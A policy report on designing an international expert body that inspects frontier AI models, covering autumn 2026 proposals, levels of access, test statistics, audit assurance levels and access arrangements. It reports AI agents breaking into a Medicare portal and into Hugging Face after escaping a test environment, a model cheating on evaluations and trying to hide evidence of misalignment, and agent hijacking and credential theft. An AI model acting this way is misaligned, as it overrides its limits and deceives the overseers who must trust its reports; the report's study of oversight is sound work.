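# Designs for an International Expert Body with Access to Frontier AI Systems

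## What such a body would do and what exists now

An international expert body for frontier AI would be a group of specialists from several countries who examine the most capable AI systems and report what they find. No such body exists. Governments and scholars have proposed similar bodies since at least 2018, and three diplomatic initiatives took up parts of the idea between September and November 2026, but none created a body. The designs differ in what the experts may see, who grants them access, who chooses them and who receives their findings.

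A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones, whether or not anyone outside its developer has used it yet. The developer is the company that builds and holds the model. The host state is the state whose law governs the developer, today mainly the United States or China. A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

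### Who knows what

The developer of a frontier model knows the most about it. The developer has the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), the training records, its own test results, and the logs of what the model did when staff used it. One or two governments know some of this, mostly because developers have voluntarily agreed to let national AI institutes test their models. Everyone else relies on what the company publishes or what a friendly government passes on. For example, Britain and Canada have agreed to share sensitive reporting on AI through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the joint text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

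Membership of that circle did not help Australia much in mid-2026. In June, OpenAI was using an AI agent internally to work on a question about public spending on medicine. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a dated account of what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

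OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for vulnerability tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for about a day and a half. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the matter until nine days after the email was sent. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that officials had no clear picture of what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York (transcript in Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

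The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese was angry about the delay between discovery and notification, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

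Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, and for perhaps the first seven or eight of them OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach either. A legal duty to report incidents would probably have shortened the next four weeks, but a state can impose that duty without international experts. Canberra was responsible for the last nine days of delay. The stronger argument for inspection is that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models, so a tester with access only to OpenAI's public products would have been examining a different system.

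The episode also suggests how little a well-connected government can know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* notes that Marles had travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company heads. By then OpenAI had had a record of the incident for about three weeks. Albanese later spoke of dozens of other cases in which agents accessed information they should not have. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that he did not know of these cases, which included breaches of US government sites, when he made his announcement. Poorer states have fewer resources. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cites a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host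 AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

### What already exists

Many of the proposals involve the United Nations, and three of its organs are relevant. The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote, and its resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Secretariat is the UN's staff, and António Guterres heads it as Secretary-General until the end of 2026.

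The UN General Assembly has already set up one expert group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel). Its 40 members assess existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and summarise it for governments. The panel has no right to inspect models, and developers are not required to give it access, documents or answers, so its members rely on what others choose to publish or share.

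National AI institutes test models, and several of them compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no authority over developers. El Balad reported at the start of December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked Britain's institute to draft international standards with industry and to make its expertise available to other states. This may be quicker than building a new body, but a state that uses the offer depends on British judgement and on whatever access to models the British have.

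### Three proposals from the autumn of 2026

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control on 21 September. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page and makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
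- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of twenty states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Most of the states are European, but they also include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026). By November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission.

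The Call leaves nearly all the design work undone. It creates no agency, fixes no thresholds and sets up no testing regime. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing but gives nobody the job of enforcing it, and it doesn't define "sufficient" access. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, which matters because the developer normally has the test results first.

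The Paris Call came out of a meeting of around fifty participants that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Both governments and companies signed it. Their main promise on inspection is to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A developer that already lets one national institute run tests could claim with some justification that it complies. Developers also promise to disclose capabilities and known risks and to be able to shut their models down, during training and internal use as well as after release. The signatories will publish "non-sensitive" evaluation findings in a standard format in a shared public repository, but the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.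 On a new institution, they agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be.

The list of signatories kept changing. The first Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch copy, published the following day, lists nine states, now including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Dutch wording also differs from the Canadian in including verification among the things on which results are urgent.

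The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to the French presidency in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron seems to have had a similar worry, since he has argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of access to markets, which would give companies a reason to comply. No government has yet made this condition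 law.

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the third event, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. Guterres asked member states there to begin talks on a multilateral AI risk management framework. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he asked them to have one by next year. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements of the framework: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for each country in putting these into practice.

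The fifth element is the closest to an expert body and the least worked out. Gill told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg before the summit that the framework should have "independent and credible oversight" while leaving countries free to make different choices. He did not say who the overseers would be or what they could demand from a company. The summit ended with an appeal by its two hosts but no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also wants a fund of about three billion dollars to build AI capacity in poorer countries, but the hosts' declaration names no donors for it. The next opportunities to advance these proposals are a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

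### Washington, Beijing and the rest

The United States, one of the two main host states, opposes a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump used his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The next day his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should develop their own expertise and institutions, and that international cooperation should concentrate on sharing best practices.

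China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the same meeting for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. A day later, in Washington, President Xi Jinping said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China also has a candidate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Chinese statements are therefore much friendlier to international bodies than American ones. But a country can want more cooperation and still keep foreigners out of its laboratories, and in his reported remarks Fu did not offer outside experts access to any Chinese developer's unreleased models.

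Many developing countries had a different objection. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN framework on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg that some governments asked then whether safety was a way to keep the technology from them, as they felt nuclear non-proliferation rules had done. She thinks agreement on the need for risk management has grown since. But a body that shared its findings with only a few rich states would seem to confirm the suspicion.

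### Where the designs come from

Much of this disagreement is about regulation, but an expert body need not regulate anything. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists eight functions that an international institution might perform, from building consensus on risks to monitoring compliance. It groups these functions into four models.

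| Model in Ho and colleagues | What it would do | Precedents they name | Difficulties they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; politicisation |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency; International Civil Aviation Organization | Fast-changing risks; persuading states to take part |
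| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear fuel bank | Technology with harmful uses as well as good ones; weak local infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing talent away from developers |

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven families: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Kratsios's objection applies most strongly to enforcement. Fu Cong's requests fall mainly under policy coordination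 and emergency response.

An expert body with access to frontier models does not fit neatly into either scheme. It would produce a report, as the IPCC does, but to write it the experts would need something like a nuclear inspector's right of entry. That right would address one criticism of the purely scientific model. Maas and Villalobos cite Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who argue that a panel on digital technology would have a harder time than the IPCC because companies restrict access to the data. The same review cites another critic, Roberts, who observes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC. Access would not replace that earlier work, and experts who have seen the same model may still disagree about how dangerous it is.

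A design that borrows from the inspectorate model also takes on its problems. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though they said the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Maas and Villalobos add that states have lately preferred to extend existing institutions rather than create new ones. They leave open whether an informal club of states would be enough at first.

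### The software-flaw case

To compare the designs, suppose an expert body tests a model that its developer has not yet released. The experts find that the model can discover unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks that exploit them. The developer disputes this, arguing that the experts' set-up gave the model help an ordinary user would not have, and that the developer's own tests came out differently. The experts could respond by publishing the flaws and their method, but until the software makers fixed the flaws, anyone who read the publication could use it to break into computers in any country.

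The software-flaw case is plausible, because the agent in the Medicare breach did something similar on a small scale. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the model had found for itself a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI reported that flaw and did not contest it, but in the software-flaw case the company and the experts disagree. A government that wants to judge their dispute for itself needs some of the details an attacker would want.

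## What experts can learn at each level of access

In the software-flaw case, the experts and the developer disagree about what a model can do. How well the experts can defend their finding depends largely on what the developer let them examine, which could range from the public chat window to the internal incident log.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude meant trying to break the model instead of working through a checklist. The group expected that developers could game fixed AI tests, as Volkswagen had gamed emissions tests by designing cars that met the standards only while regulators were testing them. Their access list already included most of what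 testers ask for today, such as fine-tuning, internal activity, training data and model versions without safety training. Developers have since granted some of this access.

Most writers now sort access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (a partial view of the inside) and white-box (a full view), but definitions vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that holds the logs of a product built on another company's model. A contract for "grey-box access" would therefore guarantee little unless it listed what the experts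 could see.

### Querying a released model

Anyone with an account can query a released model, and most outside evaluators get nothing more, according to Brundage and colleagues. With this access, they can learn what a customer can get from the product today, with its safeguards on. That is the right set-up for some questions. For example, an expert should use ordinary accounts to test whether a company would notice a criminal who splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests across several accounts. Special treatment would spoil the test.

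If the public version of a model refuses to write an attack, the expert cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without that filter. The product may also change during the test. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that switch to weaker versions without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded.

Access at this level adds almost no security risk, since the public already has it. But experts can't examine unreleased or internal models, so they couldn't study the software-flaw case or the agent in the Medicare breach.

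### Unreleased models and models without safeguards

A developer can give testers a private connection to a model before release. It can also give them a version without refusal training or filters, which testers often call "helpful-only". Experts can then test whether the model is capable of a dangerous task while there is still time to delay the release. They would need at least this level of access in the software-flaw case.

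Negative results are still weak evidence, because success depends on the prompts, tools and time that the testers provide. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations often treated models like chatbots. A model that works for hours with tools may do things it cannot do in a single reply. The developer in the software-flaw case has the opposite complaint, that the experts' set-up helped the model too much. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools, their methods for drawing out its abilities, their resources and their validity checks. The developer could use this record to rerun the experts' test, and the two sides might at least agree on which part of the set-up mattered.

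Good access to a model does not guarantee a usable measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, partly on a version without guardrails. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

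- When the testers counted cheating as failure, they got about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- When they threw out those runs, they got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- When they counted cheating as success, they got more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because OpenAI had shared other test scores.

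This level of access requires much stronger security. Attackers have reason to steal login credentials for a model without safeguards, and the model itself can cause damage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners. Some cyber tests deliberately lower the safeguards. An expert body would need an isolated test network before it accepted such a model.

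### Reasoning and internal activity

Current models usually write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An expert who can read the raw chain of thought is better able to distinguish a model that could not find a software flaw from one that found it and did not report it. Developers can give deeper access by sharing log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word fragment, or activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

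How far experts can trust the written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. If training penalized suspicious reasoning, the model may have learned to leave it out. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI refrained from training against the chain of thought, but experts can't confirm this by reading the chain of thought itself. Experts with access to activations don't have to rely on what the model writes, but activations are harder to interpret. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues called methods based on them immature. Researchers have since built probes for internal signs of behavior such as lying. These can point experts to suspicious cases but don't prove what the model was doing.

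Sharing log-probabilities poses a moderate security risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Those details would interest a competitor, but learning them is much less serious than obtaining the model itself.

### Fine-tuning and weights

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. Experts use it to find out what a determined person could train the model to do, which matters most if the developer plans to release the weights or if someone might steal them. It can also bring out abilities that a model has but does not show, including when the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Experts with full access to the weights can also alter the model's internal activity and look for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger and that questioning alone does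 not reliably reveal.

Experts cannot read a model's abilities directly from its weights. Fine-tuning a model can show them what it could become, but the fine-tuned version differs from the one the company will deploy, so the experts don't learn how often the product misbehaves. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

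Access to a model's weights carries the greatest security risk of any technical access. A stolen copy works without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. If the experts make a set of training examples that removes the model's refusals, anyone else who has the weights could use it too. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and running the experts' instructions there.

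### Company records

Training records, internal test results and incident logs let experts find out what the developer already knew. In the software-flaw case, they could check how many attempts the developer's own testers made, which tools they used, and whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI's log contained the Medicare breach, which an outside tester could hardly have discovered by querying the agent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

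Records are limited as evidence because the company under examination writes and selects them. In the weakest case, experts get only a yes-or-no assurance from the company. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Experts can get stronger evidence by rerunning a sample of the company's tests. They can also compare total computing use with the training runs the company has declared, which may reveal models it did not mention.

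This kind of review now happens repeatedly. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and it has also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR read an unredacted document for an earlier analysis, so it could state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a statement would be useful to a government that will never see the document.

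METR (2026) sorts company data into four classes of sensitivity. It puts architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive class, above access to unreleased models. An expert body may therefore find it easier to get access to an unreleased model than to get this information. Relying on non-public information can also limit what testers publish. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on such information, though the testers reported that its review did not lead them to change any conclusions.

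### Interviews with staff

A release policy might require a safety team to sign off on every model, but only the people involved can explain whether the team had enough time, whether anyone objected and who made the final decision. Brundage and colleagues knew of just one staff interview in the pilots they surveyed up to January 2026.

Interviews can't establish what a model can do. Employees may also be loyal to the company, badly informed or afraid for their jobs, so experts would want a protected channel for those who prefer to speak privately. Interviews pose a security risk because nobody can redact a conversation afterwards, and experts who visit several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. If the team is international, the host state's export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information even when the company is willing to share it.

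Experts can also work temporarily inside the company. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing the model alone would not have exposed them, because they were faults in the company's defences.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the experts want to know how often a model tries to break out of its test network. They run n independent trials and see no attempts. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is roughly e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

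With 3,000 clean trials the bound is one in a thousand, so the experts cannot exclude any lower rate. If the true rate were one in ten thousand, they would still see 3,000 clean trials about 74% of the time, and a company that ran a million similar tasks a day would get about a hundred break-out attempts daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials. At an assumed five dollars per trial, that would raise the cost from $15,000 to $15 million.

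Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials were 30 tasks run 100 times each, and the behaviour depended mainly on the task, the experts would have closer to 30 observations and a bound of about 10%. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean result should raise confidence by less than the formula suggests.

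Company records can greatly change the inference. For example, the developer might have logs of two million internal runs of the same kind and a monitor that catches half of all break-out attempts.

- If the monitor caught none, the bound is 3 divided by one million, or three per million. That is over 300 times tighter than the experts' own trials could give.
- If it caught six, the best estimate is about six per million, and nobody needs to argue any longer about whether the behaviour occurs. The experts' 3,000 clean trials are entirely compatible with this, since at that rate they would expect 0.02 cases.

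The log is now the weak point, because a developer could leave entries out and the monitor might catch far fewer than half of all attempts. Experts could test the monitor by planting known cases and counting how many it flags.

Log-probabilities also let experts calculate how likely a model is to produce a particular output without ever seeing it do so. If a dangerous command consists of five word fragments, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 in turn, the probability of the whole command is their product, one in a million. This figure covers only one exact wording after one prompt, so it can supplement trials but not replace them.

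With a version of the model that has no safeguards, or a fine-tuned one, experts can test what the model is able to do rather than how often it does it. One working attack on a previously unknown flaw shows that the model can produce such attacks, at least with the help it had. In the software-flaw case, this makes the experts' claim that the ability exists easier to prove than a developer's claim that it doesn't, which would need much more evidence.

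### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could justifiably say | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, written reasoning, some company information | In three weeks of testing, we saw no sign that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
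| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of internals, sample logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | We reran the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules this time | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | There was no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
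| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown weaknesses in trusted cryptography |

The scale covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company that owns it. A company has many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

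In January 2026 the group recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They were very unsure about these dates. They had AAL-4 in mind for checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

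Current practice is well behind this. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and most assessments fell short of that level. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation had some features of AAL-2, notably the incident information, but it was conducted over a remote connection and relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR warned readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

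An expert body would need different levels of access for different jobs. AAL-1 access would be enough to demonstrate the attacks in the software-flaw case. If governments then asked whether the developer had other models with the same ability, the experts would need at least AAL-3 access to answer with any confidence.

### Secure access arrangements

A good access arrangement has to protect both developers and experts. Developers worry that experts will leak secrets, and experts worry that a developer who sees their test questions will train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data.

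For documents and interviews, the obvious solution is a room on the company's premises where the experts work on a monitored device and nothing leaves without a check. Companies negotiating a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members read the other side's confidential files but stay out of business decisions that the files could influence. The drawbacks are that the process is slow and the company controls the building.

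Supervised queries are usually more practical for the model itself. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the experts remotely send prompts, fine-tuning jobs or requests for internal readings. The developer can restrict the commands, log every action and set accounts to expire. This setup allows even some white-box work. However, the developer can watch the tests unless the two sides agree on a way to prevent it.

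A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that hides programs and data even from the machine's owner, could solve that problem. The developer supplies the model, the experts supply the test, and only the agreed result comes out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must still be online at the same time and that such privacy tools must become more efficient for large computations. For now, an expert body would probably have to rely on rooms and supervised queries.

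With any of these methods, the two sides can agree on managed access, where inspectors see what they need to answer a set question and unrelated secrets stay hidden. Developers could abuse this by hiding too much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to borrow a rule from financial auditing and draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

The experts also have to protect confidential information within their own organization. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even among colleagues who know what it is. Only the people working on an evaluation can see the model's output. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because an outsider could work out by elimination which models they can access.

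These precautions did not keep attackers away. In March 2026 someone found a badly secured server belonging to a METR researcher and got its access key by asking the AI agent running on it. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 of public-model credits. In May a group that may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a database that the public could query mistakenly contained some sensitive model data, and a bug made it accessible. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never used it. An international body with unreleased models from several companies would be a more attractive target, and it would also have to protect whatever it may pass to governments.

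### Staff, computing power and time

Testers are usually short of time. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the models of 2023 to get at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, about as long as GPT-4 had spent in pre-release evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is enough time for a team to run the tests it already has, but usually not to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability or repeat the ones that failed.

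Extra access is often wasted if experts don't also get more time, since nobody can read thousands of pages of training records in five days. Log-probabilities can save some time because they allow firmer results from fewer trials, but they don't help a team that hasn't yet worked out what to test.

Computing power can also restrict what experts learn. Brundage and colleagues describe very low limits on how many queries testers may send, and connection faults that appear only after hours of running. Large evaluations use a lot of computing power, and METR was slow to notice the March theft partly because heavy use and strange error messages were normal for it. Developers often supply computing power for free, which saves money but lets them decide how many trials the experts can run. An expert body with its own budget could at least pay for more of it.

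No single person has all the skills these evaluations require. A team looking for software flaws would need people who can find and exploit them, people who can get the best performance out of a model, a statistician and someone to secure the test network. It would also need investigators to examine company records and conduct interviews, and they would have to know how organisations hide problems, often from themselves. The developer has to provide staff time as well, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that it appoint one liaison for the whole evaluation.

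Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. At these prices, one AAL-2 audit a year at each of six developers would cost an expert body at least $6 million a year, before offices, translation and its own security. That is a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and the body would probably find it harder to recruit enough qualified people than to raise the money.

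Any team will sometimes have to report with less access or time than it wanted. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models, follows the sensible rule of stating in its reports which versions of the model it had, for how long, and how any shortfall is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk.

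## Who can grant access to a model

Experts need access before they can test a model or read a company's logs, and today the developer almost always grants it. A host state can also order a developer to give access or forbid it from doing so, and states could agree in a treaty to allow inspections. These routes differ most in what happens after a refusal.

### The developer's consent

Developers most often grant access through voluntary agreements with national AI institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results of one such agreement. In July 2025, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination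 worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The US and UK institutes also worked with OpenAI to attack its safeguards against biological misuse.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. According to CAISI, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release, joint research and tests in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none.

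Under these agreements, the institute has to ask for access, and a company can legally refuse. The terms can also change with the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, and the centre had no permanent legal standing. On 2 June President Trump signed an order for federal vetting of the top models, which O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, also describes as voluntary. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so an international body that wanted the same terms as Washington could not have read them.

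The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Developers that agreed to give a technical agency access to their models may now be dealing with the president's staff as well.

### From a pledge to a contract

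OpenAI's dealings with outside assessors in the autumn of 2026 show how much a developer can narrow the access it has consented to before it signs an agreement. In July the company had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

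On 12 September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Nine weeks later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. They can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.
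- METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far that used reinforcement learning (training by reward). Within that run METR sets its own priorities.
- Transluce gets models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

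Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that the assessments were happening, since nobody was forcing OpenAI, but judged that they did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because few new employees would work under terms like these.

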